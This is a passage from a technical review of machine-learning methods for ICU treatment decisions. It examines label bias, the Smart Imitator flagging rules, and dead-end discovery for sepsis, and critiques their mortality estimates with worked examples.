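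Unlike a method that has only vital signs and doses, doctors who review charts can read in the notes that a patient was receiving comfort care, or that a high dose was a last resort, and so avoid labelling good decisions as bad. The learned cost can reflect that judgement only if the recorded state also distinguishes these cases from others.

Incident reports would take less work to collect, since staff already write them. They would also suit SafeMIL and OSIL, which allow for unreported harm in the unlabelled set. But staff report what strikes them as unusual, so they would probably report a pump set to ten times the intended dose but not low blood pressure left untreated, because clinicians leave it untreated so often. If untreated low pressure is as common in the reported stays as in the others, then $h=u$ and the labels give SafeMIL no basis for assigning it a cost. Labels can expose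 a shared habit only if the people supplying them recognise it as harmful.

### Reviewers who know the outcome

People often judge a decision more harshly after it has turned out badly, a tendency known as outcome bias. This could affect a learned cost. In the earlier example of confounding by severity, with 1,000 patients and a stronger treatment that saved lives, suppose reviewers flag the care of 30% of the patients who died and 5% of those who survived, regardless of the treatment, or about 115 stays in total.

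| Patients | Treatment | Share of all stays | Share of flagged stays | SafeMIL's cost, with very large bags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less sick | Weaker | 45% | 29% | 0 |
| Less sick | Stronger | 5% | 3% | 0 |
| Sicker | Weaker | 10% | 15% | 1 |
| Sicker | Stronger | 40% | 52% | 1 |

The learned cost identifies the sicker patients but does not distinguish between their treatments. The result would be worse if the records did not include severity. The stronger treatment makes up 55% of flagged stays but 45% of all stays, so the method would give it a cost of 1 even though it is the better treatment.

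Hiding the outcome from reviewers would help, although they may guess it from the last days of the chart. Comparing only patients who were equally sick at the start would also help. Among the sicker patients, these biased reviewers flag 15% of those who had the stronger treatment and 17.5% of those who had the weaker one, which is at least the correct order.

### Wrong labels and disagreement

Random labelling mistakes do less damage. If a fraction $e$ of the bad examples are really ordinary trajectories, the difference $h-u$ is multiplied by $1-e$, so it shrinks but keeps its sign. The results for OSIL on the circling task fit this. With 20% of the bad examples mislabelled, OSIL still did better than the comparison methods, and its performance fell gradually as the share rose to 50%.

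Wrong rankings weaken PBICRL's penalties in a similar way. Suppose many reviewers compare pairs like stays A and B above, with no margin, and some rank B higher by mistake. The penalty that best fits their rankings is 6.0 if 10% are wrong and 2.6 if 30% are wrong. If the reviewers rank at random, it is still 0.5, because without a penalty the model would predict that they usually prefer B, which has the higher written reward.

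Having two reviewers judge each pair helps estimate the error rate. If each is wrong 10% of the time, independently, they agree on 82% of pairs. If each is wrong 30% of the time, they agree on only 58%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. But reviewers who trained at the same hospital may agree because they share a mistaken habit, so high agreement doesn't show that the labels are right. Reviewers from hospitals with different practices would probably agree less, but their disagreements would show which judgements depend on local custom.

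### Patients' and physicians' preferences

People can disagree without either side being mistaken. A patient may accept a higher risk of death to avoid weeks on a ventilator, while the physician ranks survival first. Templin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, simulate how a system might combine two such views. They use a language model to represent the same clinical scenario twice, once from the community's perspective and once from the physicians'. A small network scores each version, and a learned weight combines the two scores into a single prediction.

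The simulated community feedback was plentiful but noisy, while the physicians' feedback was sparse and biased. The learned weight moved towards the physicians as the researchers made the community feedback noisier, and towards the community as they made the physicians' feedback more biased.

This is only weak evidence about clinical preferences because no real patients or physicians took part, and Templin and colleagues call for a test with real community input. PiPrO also predicts an outcome rather than learning a constraint. The results do show that the combined answer depends on how reliable each group's feedback is, which a method that pools all the rankings would not account for.

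But PiPrO applies the same weight to every case, which is probably too crude for safety limits. Physicians usually know more about which dose damages the kidneys, while patients know more about which side effects they would accept. With a single weight, trusting patients more about side effects would also mean trusting them more about doses. For constraint inference, it might work better to ask physicians to rank treatments by danger, ask patients which risks are worth taking, and learn the two separately.

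## Smart Imitator: sorting clinicians' decisions by their immediate effect

Having people review thousands of hospital stays is slow. *Smart Imitator* (Perera, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a written rule that flags a decision if the patient gets worse right afterwards. The method learns from both the flagged and the unflagged decisions, whereas much of the earlier work on hospital records assumed that every recorded decision was good.

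### Treating clinicians as optimal

In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) tried to infer what clinicians aim for when they take patients off a ventilator and adjust their sedation. They describe the recorded treatment as "presumably optimal". They excluded MIMIC-III patients who spent less than 24 hours on a ventilator or did not leave hospital successfully, and studied 707 admissions in which the sedative was propofol.

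Doctors helped write a reward with seven parts, including stable vital signs and successful removal of the breathing tube. The weights of the parts were unknown. As in constraint inference, the model treats choices with more expected reward as exponentially more likely. It therefore assumes that the best action is always the most likely one, so anything clinicians do regularly looks like the right choice.

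The policy with the learned weights matched the clinicians' combined decisions 53.9% of the time, compared with 53.5% for a policy with seven equal weights. It matched 99.7% of ventilator decisions, but the time steps were only ten minutes long, so a rule of never changing anything would also match well over 99%. It matched sedation decisions more often for patients who did worse, with 63.4% among those who needed the breathing tube more than once and 44.5% among those who came off the ventilator at the first attempt.

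The largest learned weight, 0.28, belongs to a term that Yu and colleagues describe as penalizing each additional hour on the ventilator. The printed formula adds this term to the reward instead of subtracting it. If the formula is right, the method treats clinicians' usual decision to leave patients on the ventilator as a preference for keeping them there.

Yu and Huang used the same kind of inference for 14,012 sepsis patients, again leaving out failed treatments. Their policies generally recommended 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor than the clinicians gave.

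Plain imitation predicts what a clinician would do, without using a reward. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) objects that this ignores patients' outcomes. If every doctor in a community prescribed statins based on cholesterol levels alone, an imitator would do the same, whatever the effect on patients' hearts.

Researchers still use plain imitation as a baseline. Golivand Darvishvand, Skinner and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO*, trained models on the records of 78 children connected to a machine that takes over the work of the heart or lungs. The records do not list the clinicians' interventions, so they inferred them from changes in the measurements. For example, they counted a fall of more than five percentage points in a child's oxygen saturation within an hour as a clinician's decision to lower it. The models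 may therefore have learned to imitate some decisions that no clinician made, because the child was getting worse.

### Copying the survivors' care

A simple way to avoid copying bad treatment is to copy only the treatment of patients who survived. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Cooperative Imitation Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, note that earlier imitation models did this and largely ignored patients who died. Their method, ACIL, also uses the records of patients who died, as examples of what not to do.

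Whether a patient survived is little evidence of whether each decision was good, though. In the earlier example of confounding by severity, a stronger treatment cut deaths among the sicker patients from 50% to 40%, and clinicians gave it to 80% of them. Of these sicker patients, 83% of those who survived had received it, as had 76% of those who died. Imitating only the decisions made for survivors would therefore be nearly the same as imitating all the decisions.

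Perera and colleagues add that the same decision can appear in both groups, because a patient can survive a bad dose or die despite a good one. A method that labels whole stays then learns that the same dose is both right and wrong, so they label each decision separately.

### The flagging rules

The researchers wrote two rules for sepsis and one for type 2 diabetes, with help from clinical experts. The sepsis rules use the SOFA score, which adds up points for failing organs, and lactate, which tends to rise in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The diabetes rule uses HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the past two to three months.

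| Rule | Flags a decision if, at the next time step... |
|---|---|
| Basic sepsis rule | SOFA has risen, lactate has risen and is at least 4, and mean blood pressure is below 70 or above 80 |
| Comparative sepsis rule | the patient's harm score is above the average for similar patients |
| Diabetes rule | HbA1c and fasting blood glucose have both risen |

(The printed basic rule has no brackets around the two blood-pressure conditions. Read literally, it would flag every patient with a pressure above 80.)

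The harm score runs from 0 to 3. A patient gets one point if SOFA has risen, one if lactate has risen and is above 2, and one if mean blood pressure has fallen and is below 65. A time step is four hours in sepsis and the interval between hospital visits in diabetes.

Perera and colleagues introduced the comparative rule because a very sick patient may get worse even on the best available treatment. They intend it to penalise a decision only when a clearly better treatment existed. But the rule sorts patients into clusters by condition and compares each patient's harm score with the average of the whole cluster, whatever treatment its members received, so it never compares treatments.

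Suppose every patient in a cluster gets the same dose, and 60% score 0, 30% score 1 and 10% score 2. The average is 0.5, so the rule flags 40% of the decisions. But the records contain no better option, because no clinician in the cluster tried anything else, and the flagged patients did worse only by chance.

### From flags to a reward

The method turns the flags into a treatment policy like this:

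1. Train a "nonoptimal" policy to imitate the flagged decisions.
2. Train an "optimal" policy with two classifiers. The adversarial one tries to tell the policy's decisions from the unflagged records, and the policy learns to fool it. The cooperative one separates flagged decisions from everything else, and the policy learns to help it by staying away from them.
3. Create a "suboptimal" policy by picking the optimal policy's action with probability $\alpha=0.5$ and the nonoptimal policy's action otherwise, then imitating the mixture.
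4. Apply all three policies to the recorded states of a separate group of patients, and fit a reward that ranks optimal above suboptimal above nonoptimal.
5. Train the final policy on that reward with deep Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the total future reward of each action.

The two classifiers come from ACIL, which used them to separate survivors from deceased patients. The patent application *Adversarial cooperative imitation learning for dynamic treatment* describes the ideal policy as one whose distribution of decisions is as close as possible to that of the good examples and as far as possible from that of the bad ones.

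For example, suppose 900 similar patients receive treatment A and 100 receive treatment B. The rule flags every decision after which the patient gets worse, which is 30% of the A decisions and 40% of the B decisions.

| Decisions | Treatment A | Treatment B | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 270 | 40 | 87% |
| Unflagged | 630 | 60 | 91% |

The nonoptimal policy imitates the flagged decisions. Treatment A, the better one, is so common that most of these decisions give it, so the policy mostly gives A too. The optimal policy gives A slightly more often. If avoiding flagged decisions counts half as much as matching unflagged ones, it gives A about 95% of the time, more often than clinicians did in either the flagged or the unflagged records. The method can therefore improve on the clinicians, but the two policies it ranks may differ only a little.

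The suboptimal policy adds no information about patients, since it is a mixture of the other two. Perera and colleagues chose 0.5 because sepsis treatment varies widely, and they left other values for later work.

Fitting the reward uses the same idea as the human rankings in the previous section, with the order of the policies in place of a reviewer's judgement. For a better-ranked sequence of actions $a_t$ and a worse one $a'_t$, the main part of the loss is

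$$-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_t R(s_t,a_t)-\sum_t R(s_t,a'_t)\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability. Both sums use the same recorded states $s_t$, because nobody knows how the patient would have responded to the other actions. Now add any function $b(s)$ of the patient's condition to the reward. It appears in both sums and cancels, so the loss stays the same.

The method can therefore learn from the ranking which action suits a given condition, but not which conditions are worth reaching. This matters in the last step because deep Q-learning chooses actions partly for the conditions they lead to, so two rewards that fit the ranking equally well could favour opposite treatments. Perera and colleagues report that the learned reward is higher on average for survivors, although they did not train it on deaths. This is somewhat reassuring, but the training does not guarantee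 it.

### The estimated fall in deaths

The abstract reports 19,711 sepsis trajectories and 7,234 diabetes trajectories. The main text reports 12,305 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV and 1,601 diabetes patients from a hospital in Singapore, and does not explain how these figures relate to those in the abstract. A quarter of the patients in each group formed the test set.

The comparison included five other methods. D3QN and NFQ are reinforcement-learning methods with a hand-written reward. POfD imitates the clinicians but also explores alternatives, and IC-GAIL imitates only decisions that score well, here according to the comparative rule. The fifth was ACIL. For sepsis, the results were:

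| Policy | Estimated return | Effective sample size | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 9.40 | 37,915 | 21.36% |
| POfD | 3.85 | 91 | 18.63% |
| IC-GAIL | 7.44 | 251 | 18.25% |
| ACIL | 0.83 | 545 | 17.29% |
| NFQ | 12.80 | 80 | 16.04% |
| D3QN | 3.47 | 1,266 | 14.76% |
| Smart Imitator, basic rule | 19.66 | 733 | 12.15% |
| Smart Imitator, comparative rule | 20.40 | 860 | 11.87% |

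The headline figure of 19.6% is the relative reduction from D3QN's 14.76% to Smart Imitator's 11.87%, a difference of 2.89 percentage points. In diabetes, the outcome was the share of patients with an HbA1c of at least 7% at the end of treatment. The estimate was 58.2% for Smart Imitator and 66.4% for NFQ, the best alternative, a relative reduction of 12.2%. The clinicians' figure was 73.6%.

No doctor treated a patient with any of these policies. The mortality figures come from grouping recorded stays by expected return and calculating the share of deaths in each group. Yu and Huang, who describe a similar procedure in more detail, estimated the value of each recorded decision, grouped the decisions by value, and plotted the share of patients in each group who later died. They then estimated the return of their new policy and read the matching mortality off the curve, which was 11.3%, compared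 with 14.5% for the clinicians.

Illness severity confounds such a curve, just as it confounds the survival-based score for the Constraint Transformer. Using the curve to estimate a new policy's mortality assumes that better treatment would give sick patients the same survival rate as patients who were never that sick.

The sepsis results also look inconsistent. Four of the five comparison methods have both a lower estimated return and a lower estimated mortality than the clinicians. This would be impossible if every mortality estimate came from a single curve on which higher returns mean fewer deaths. Perera and colleagues plot a separate curve for each policy, which may explain it, but then the 19.6% figure compares points on two different curves. Even POfD, which mostly imitates the clinicians, supposedly prevents 13% of their patients' deaths.

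The effective sample size measures how much of the data supports the estimated return. For the comparative rule it is 860 of 37,915 decisions, or 2.3%. That corresponds to about 70 complete stays if the test set holds a quarter of the 12,305 patients. The paper reports a mortality of 11.87% with a margin of 0.01 percentage points. Even a death rate counted directly from 3,000 patients would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the margin leaves out most of the uncertainty.

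Perera and colleagues also compared mortality with the difference between the recommended dose and the dose the clinician gave. Mortality was mostly lowest where the two agreed. This pattern did not hold among the sickest patients for vasopressors under the basic rule or for fluids under the comparative rule, and these are the patients for whom a wrong dose is probably most dangerous. The researchers attribute the exceptions to the small number of such patients. Even where the pattern holds, differences in severity may explain part of it, because the middle group covers SOFA scores from 5 to 15.

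Smart Imitator recommends more vasopressor than clinicians gave, while Yu and Huang's policies recommend about a third less. Both papers use records from the same Boston hospital and estimate that their changes would save lives. The Smart Imitator paper describes the clinical support for its changes as recent, but it cites a 2004 review for vasopressors. *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* describes bedside use of such models as "still a long way off", and Perera and colleagues themselves call for prospective trials.

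### Turning the flags into a constraint

Smart Imitator produces a reward, so its policy can accept harm now for benefit later. If a flagged dose reduces the reward by 1 now but adds 0.3 in each of the next four steps, the policy will choose it. A constraint would limit the harm no matter how large the later benefit.

To build one, researchers would first need a cost for each action. The probability of a flag is an obvious choice, but the sickest patients may get worse on any treatment, and a strict bound would then rule out every option. One could subtract the risk of the best alternative:

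$$c(s,a)=P(\text{flag}\mid s,a)-\min_b P(\text{flag}\mid s,b).$$

In the example with two treatments, A has a cost of 0 and B a cost of 0.10. The comparative rule lacks this comparison between treatments, which requires enough records of each alternative. If a treatment has a 40% risk of harm, there is an 8% chance that none of five patients will be harmed. With 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, a rarely used one may well look harmless by luck.

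The researchers would then have to choose how much additional risk to allow and train the policy under that limit. They could also use the flags in place of human labels in a method such as SafeMIL. However, B makes up 13% of flagged decisions and 10% of all decisions, so with very large bags SafeMIL would give B the maximum cost of 1, turning a ten-point difference in risk into a complete ban.

### What the rules get wrong

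Any errors in the flags would carry over into such a constraint. A patient with sepsis can get worse because the infection is spreading, whatever the clinician did in the previous four hours. The basic rule can flag a decision only if the patient's lactate reaches 4, so most flagged decisions involve very sick patients, who tend to get high doses.

The drug itself can also raise the SOFA score. Low blood pressure alone adds at most one point, while treatment with noradrenaline, the most common vasopressor, adds at least three. Starting the drug could therefore count as harm even if the patient improved, depending on how the researchers aligned doses and scores in time.

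Missing measurements cause the opposite error. Perera and colleagues fill each gap with the last known value, so if nobody measures lactate, it does not rise in the data and the basic rule cannot flag the decision. When someone next measures it, the whole increase counts against the most recent decision. A clinician who neglects to monitor a patient can therefore look better than one who checks.

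The thresholds reflect the researchers' judgement of a good result. A rise in blood pressure to 85 counts towards a flag under the basic rule but not under the comparative one. The two rules still produced almost the same estimated mortality, which the researchers take as a sign of robustness. The similarity could also mean that the flags have little effect on the estimate. Training the method on randomly chosen flags would help settle this.

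Clinical notes are another possible source of judgement. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses them to learn a reward for sepsis treatment. The paper reports that this reward is more strongly linked with patients' recovery than one based on NEWS2, a standard score of vital signs. But notes also reflect what clinicians at that hospital consider good care.

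The comparative rule has difficulty detecting habits that clinicians share. Suppose they often leave very low arterial pressure untreated, as they did in the sepsis audit. If an untreated patient's pressure stays at 52, it has not fallen, so it adds nothing to the harm score. If it does fall, the harm score rises, but the cluster average already includes all the other untreated patients, so the result looks more normal the more common the omission is.

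All three rules miss harm that appears later. A large volume of fluid may raise blood pressure within four hours and fill the lungs the next day. In diabetes, too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, but the rule flags only increases, so an overdose that lowers both measurements is counted as good treatment.

*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) instead ranks each whole stay, then uses Bayesian inference to divide the rank among the individual decisions, on the grounds that most are routine and only a few determine whether a patient goes into shock. This could in principle catch a harmful dose whose effects take days to appear. But the method has to infer from the records which of the many decisions before the outcome was responsible, and the sickest patients will still have more bad outcomes.

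## Medical dead-ends: learning what to avoid from patients who died

The flagging rules in Smart Imitator cover only one step ahead, so they miss treatments whose harm appears days later. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) instead uses how each patient's stay ended. Its method, dead-end discovery, estimates which treatments tend to leave patients in a state where they can no longer be saved. It evaluates a treatment by what happened to the patients who received it, regardless of how many clinicians chose it, so it doesn't assume that clinicians acted safely or optimally.

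The method looks for treatments to avoid rather than the best treatment. Many deaths after one treatment may be enough to advise against it, whereas finding the best one would require knowing how every alternative turns out.

### Dead-ends and the security condition

A dead-end is a state from which the patient will die whatever anyone does. Death may be days away, but every state until then is also a dead-end. Fang and colleagues cite this idea to explain why even an ideal sepsis policy could hardly reduce mortality to zero. The opposite is a rescue state, from which the right treatment at each step makes recovery certain, although the patient can still die if someone chooses badly.

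The security condition limits how often a policy may choose a treatment that leads to dead-ends. Write $P_D(s,a)$ for the probability that treatment $a$ in state $s$ leads to a dead-end at the next step, and $F_D(s,a)$ for the probability that the patient dies at that step. For any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$P_D(s,a)+F_D(s,a)\ge\lambda\;\;\Longrightarrow\;\;\pi(a\mid s)\le 1-\lambda .$$

If a treatment leads to a dead-end with probability 0.7 and never causes immediate death, the policy may choose it at most 30% of the time. The policy may never choose a treatment that always leads to a dead-end.

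Nobody can read these probabilities from the records, which show when patients died but not when their deaths became unavoidable.

### A value function that counts only deaths

Fatemi and colleagues avoid this problem with a reward of −1 when the patient dies and 0 at every other step. A stay's total is then −1 if the patient dies and 0 if the patient recovers. Let $Q_D^*(s,a)$ be the expected total after giving treatment $a$ in state $s$, if every later treatment is the best one for avoiding death. Then $-Q_D^*(s,a)$ is the lowest achievable probability of death after that treatment. This equality holds only without discounting. With $\gamma=0.9$, a death ten steps away would count for about a third as much as an immediate one.

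One step after the treatment, there are four possibilities:

- The patient has died, which contributes −1.
- The patient is in a dead-end, which also contributes −1, because death is certain.
- The patient has recovered, which contributes 0.
- The patient is in some other state, which contributes minus the probability of dying despite the best later care.

Weighting each by its probability gives (with the $(s,a)$ left out to save space)

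$$-Q_D^*=P_D+F_D+M_D,$$

where $M_D$ is the probability that the patient avoids death and a dead-end at this step but dies later despite the best care. Since $M_D$ can't be negative, $-Q_D^*$ is at least $P_D+F_D$. If $P_D+F_D\ge\lambda$, then $1+Q_D^*\le1-\lambda$. A policy that keeps to

$$\pi(a\mid s)\le 1+Q_D^*(s,a)$$

therefore satisfies the security condition for every $\lambda$ at once. The right-hand side is the patient's best remaining chance of survival after that treatment.

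Suppose treatment A leads to a dead-end with probability 0.7, and 10% of the other patients die later despite the best care. Then $-Q_D^*=0.7+0.3\times0.1=0.73$, and the cap is 27%, slightly stricter than the required 30%. Treatment B leads to a dead-end with probability 0.1 and has the same later risk, so its cap is 81%. If these are the only two options, the policy must give A at least 19% of the time, although B is much better, because the condition limits each treatment separately without comparing them. In a dead-end, every cap is zero, so no policy can satisfy the condition.

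Fatemi and colleagues prove that rough estimates of $Q_D^*$ can still guarantee security, provided that the estimates for dead-ends are −1 and the others are not too optimistic. This makes the problem easier than finding the best treatment. A dead-end has the same value whatever treatment follows, so the method can learn that value without knowing which later treatment is best. If the estimates for dead-ends only reach −0.8, the cap on the probability of choosing a treatment with a 0.7 risk of leading to a dead-end rises from 30% to 44%. The researchers acknowledge that neural networks may not meet the proof's conditions.

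### Two networks and 19,611 patients

The D-network estimates $Q_D^*$. The R-network estimates the best chance of recovery, $Q_R^*$, from a reward of +1 for recovery and 0 otherwise. Since every stay ends in either death or discharge, $Q_R^*$ would equal $1+Q_D^*$ if both estimates were exact, and the R-network would be redundant. In practice, the R-network helps catch the D-network's errors, because the method raises a flag only when both agree. A third network condenses the patient's history into the 64 numbers that serve as the state.

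The researchers used MIMIC-III records of 19,611 patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. Each step covers four hours, and the 25 possible treatments combine five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor. The test set contained 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died.

Because deaths are rare, each training batch of 64 steps includes two extra steps from the end of a fatal stay. If the average stay has 12 steps, this makes deaths about five times as common in training as in the records. A treatment that kills 10% of patients at the next step would then appear to kill 36%. The estimates can still rank treatments by risk, but they aren't the reliable probabilities that the cap requires.

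Fatemi and colleagues flag treatments instead of using the cap to choose them. They raise a red flag on a treatment if the D-network's value is at most −0.25 and the R-network's is at most 0.75. A yellow flag uses looser thresholds of −0.15 and 0.85. To flag a patient's condition, they apply the same thresholds to the median value of the 25 treatments.

The table shows the share of test patients with a red flag at different times before discharge or the last record before death.

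| Hours before the end | Treatment: survivors | Treatment: died | Condition: survivors | Condition: died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 48 | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| 24 | 0.6% | 12.2% | 0.1% | 10.6% |
| 12 | 0.4% | 12.8% | 0.2% | 14.7% |
| 8 | 0.6% | 13.4% | 0.2% | 17.8% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 20.1% | 0.3% | 22.0% |

Red flags are rare among survivors and become more common as death approaches. They also last longer in patients who die, 32.6% of whom stayed red for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. But even four hours before the end, 78% of the patients who died had no red flag on their condition, and over half had no yellow one either. The rates are also calculated by counting back from an end point that a hospital would not know in advance. A system that checked every patient at every step would have more chances to raise a false alarm.

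### Flagged patients who survived

In theory a dead-end has a value of −1, but the threshold for a red flag is only −0.25, which nominally means a 25% risk of death. Fatemi and colleagues chose that threshold to balance missed deaths against false alarms, and they warn against treating red flags as exact dead-ends. In a small grid game with known dead-ends, a threshold of −0.7 identified most of them.

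Another of their analyses shows that patients can be flagged without having reached a true dead-end, which nobody survives. They selected test patients with at least 24 hours of records before their first red or yellow flag and at least 16 hours after it. Of these, 77 survived and 74 died.

Using the median also departs from the definition, under which a state is a dead-end only if even the best treatment fails. The median can cross the threshold when about half the treatments look dangerous, even if another treatment would save the patient. The researchers use the median because the highest of 25 uncertain estimates is often an overestimate.

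The paper's introduction states that 12% of treatments given to terminally ill patients reduce their chances of survival. This seems to be the 12.2% in the table, the share of treatments red-flagged a day before the end. However, 10.6% of these patients also had a red flag on their condition, so many of the treatments may have looked dangerous only because most options did. In the last 12 hours, the method flagged patients' conditions more often than the treatments they received, so in some cases the clinicians' choice looked safer than the median alternative.

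The paper's analysis of first flags comes closer to showing that treatment contributed. The estimated values fell four to eight hours before the flag, as clinicians sharply increased fluids and vasopressors, and the networks rated other available treatments as clearly safer. But a sudden deterioration would also lower the values and make clinicians raise the doses. Before the values fell, the survivors and the patients who died looked very similar in the records. The researchers take this as evidence that the groups weren't inherently different, but clinicians may have seen differences that the records don't contain.

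### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an average can make a dangerous treatment look too safe. Their version, DistDeD, estimates the whole distribution of outcomes and uses the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$. This average is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. It is never higher than the ordinary average, so

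$$-\text{CVaR}_\alpha\;\ge\;-Q_D^*\;\ge\;P_D+F_D,$$

and a cap of $1+\text{CVaR}_\alpha$ also satisfies the security condition.

Since a stay's total is always −1 or 0, we can work out the exact effect. If the lowest achievable risk of death is $p$, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=-\min(1,\;p/\alpha).$$

For a treatment with a 20% risk of death, the ordinary cap is 80%. With $\alpha=0.4$, the cap falls to 50% because half of the worst 40% of outcomes are deaths. With $\alpha=0.2$ or less, the cap is zero, as if death were certain. For very sick patients, a small $\alpha$ could rule out every treatment.

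Killian and colleagues tested DistDeD on 6,188 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-IV, of whom 836 died. It raised its first warning about 10 hours earlier on average than the original method. But warnings came earlier by a similar amount for patients who survived, so part of this gain comes from flagging all patients sooner.

The area under the curve (AUC) is a fairer measure because it accounts for false alarms. It is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor.

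| Version | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original method | 0.663 |
| With a penalty on treatments absent from the records | 0.769 |
| With the full distribution of outcomes | 0.774 |
| With both (DistDeD) | 0.791 |

This is a real improvement, but it more likely comes from better estimates than from greater caution. Dividing every risk by $\alpha$ never reverses the order of two patients, so it could not raise the AUC if the estimates were perfect. The penalty alone provides most of the gain.

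### When death follows a decision to stop treatment

Dead-end discovery assumes that recorded outcomes show what treatments cause, rather than that clinicians were safe. Confounding by severity is one reason to doubt this new assumption. Fang and colleagues cite 90% mortality for vasopressor doses above 1.0 micrograms. A value function trained on such records would rate these doses as almost hopeless, even though doctors mostly give them to patients already close to death.

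Some patients also die because they, their families or their doctors decide to stop treatment. Fatemi and colleagues include these deaths. They publish notes from three patients who died, partly to confirm that dead-ends exist, and all three sets mention a possible or actual move to comfort care. One family requested it eight hours after the last report shown, and the patient died soon afterwards.

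Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, point out that hospital records often have no label for decisions to withdraw life support. They cite research in which the share of patients who died in intensive care after staff withdrew life support ranged from 0% to 84% of all deaths there.

The 25 treatments in dead-end discovery cover only fluids and vasopressors, so when a patient dies after staff remove a breathing tube, the method attributes the death to whatever drugs the patient was receiving. Suppose 100 similar patients would each have a 40% chance of surviving with full treatment. If staff withdraw life support from 30 of them, those 30 die, and the rest die at the expected rate, there are 72 deaths instead of 60. The method then overestimates how hopeless the condition is, and doctors who trusted its flags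 might withdraw treatment from future patients even earlier. Both dead-end papers warn against using the flags to deny patients treatment.

Ren and Liao found a suspicious pattern in a model trained on MIMIC-III sepsis records to imitate clinicians, though they didn't test dead-end discovery. When they artificially raised patients' lactate, a sign of worsening shock for which guidelines call for more treatment, the model recommended up to about 15% less treatment. They attribute this to comfort care in the training data, which is plausible, but their test doesn't establish the cause. The model matched clinicians more closely by the usual measure than the alternative that correctly increased treatment.

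### Treatments that nobody tried

A state is a dead-end only if no treatment would have worked, but the records include only the treatments that clinicians tried. If clinicians used three of the 25 treatment combinations in some state, the networks have to extrapolate values for the other 22, and the median is probably one of these extrapolated values.

DistDeD's penalty deliberately makes such guesses pessimistic. This is sensible when choosing a treatment, because it discourages options with no evidence behind them. But when the question is whether a patient can still be saved, the penalty makes untried treatments look deadly, so DistDeD may flag a state partly because clinicians tried few treatments in it. As Zhao notes, cautious offline learning can't recover treatment effects that the data don't identify.

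Even for treatments that clinicians did use, a few deaths are weak evidence of how lethal a treatment is. If ten similar patients received a treatment and all died, the true survival rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper 95% confidence limit). Showing that it is below 1% would require 299 deaths with no survivors. The training set contained only 1,509 deaths across all states and treatments.

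The grid game had no such shortage, because Killian and colleagues trained both methods on a million random moves. No hospital could choose patients' treatments at random to collect similar data. The medical tests of both methods also used records from the same Boston hospital. Fatemi and colleagues did not ask clinicians to review the flagged treatments.

### Harm other than death

The death-only value function reflects only whether a patient survives, so two treatments with the same survival rate get the same value even if one destroys the kidneys. A death counts in the data only if it comes within 48 hours of the last observation, so a patient who leaves intensive care and dies a week later counts as a success.

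A value function that counts only deaths would leave patients in severe pain for a tiny gain in survival. In a true dead-end, where relieving pain may be the most useful thing left to do, it gives every treatment a value of −1 and so offers no guidance. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) criticises earlier work on sedation for the opposite fault, not accounting for mortality. It describes a balance between relieving pain and keeping patients stable, because the drugs can have life-threatening effects.

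Killian and colleagues note that their framework handles only an outcome that either happens or doesn't, recorded at the end of the stay. One could add a separate value function for each kind of harm, such as kidney failure, but pain doesn't fit because it varies from hour to hour.

### The same records under constraint inference

Suppose 1,000 patients look the same in the records. Clinicians give 800 of them treatment A, and 560 die. They give the other 200 treatment B, and 40 die. Assume that the written reward treats A and B equally.

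The usual likelihood model for constraint inference expects each treatment half the time if nothing is forbidden. Clinicians chose B only 20% of the time, so the best fit gives A a feasibility of 1 and B a feasibility of 0.25. Dead-end discovery ignores how popular the treatments are and looks at the deaths. (To keep the calculation simple, assume that the observed death rates are the lowest achievable.)

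| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | 80% | 20% |
| Deaths | 70% | 20% |
| Cost from constraint inference | 0 | 0.75 |
| Cap from dead-end discovery | 30% | 80% |
| Flag from dead-end discovery | Red | Yellow |

Each additional patient who receives A and dies makes the methods' results differ more, because constraint inference counts the record as another example of acceptable treatment, while dead-end discovery counts it as another death after A.

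If the patients really are alike, dead-end discovery is right, and giving B to everyone would have prevented 400 deaths. This could happen when most clinicians share a harmful habit. But if clinicians gave A to patients who were sicker in ways the records don't show, A may be the best treatment for those patients, and constraint inference would be right to allow it.

The opposite problem arises when a treatment is so dangerous that clinicians never use it. Constraint inference can forbid the treatment if the reward makes it attractive, but dead-end discovery has no data on deaths from it, so its networks' estimates of the risk are guesses.

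## Written limits and staying close to common practice

Researchers can rule out dangerous treatments by writing down a limit, for example on how fast a dose may change, instead of inferring one from clinicians' behaviour. They can also let the agent depart from clinicians' choices only where the records contain enough examples of the alternative treatment. Neither approach relies on the assumption that clinicians passed up reward because pursuing it was dangerous, so the clinicians need not have acted optimally.

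### A limit on sudden dose changes

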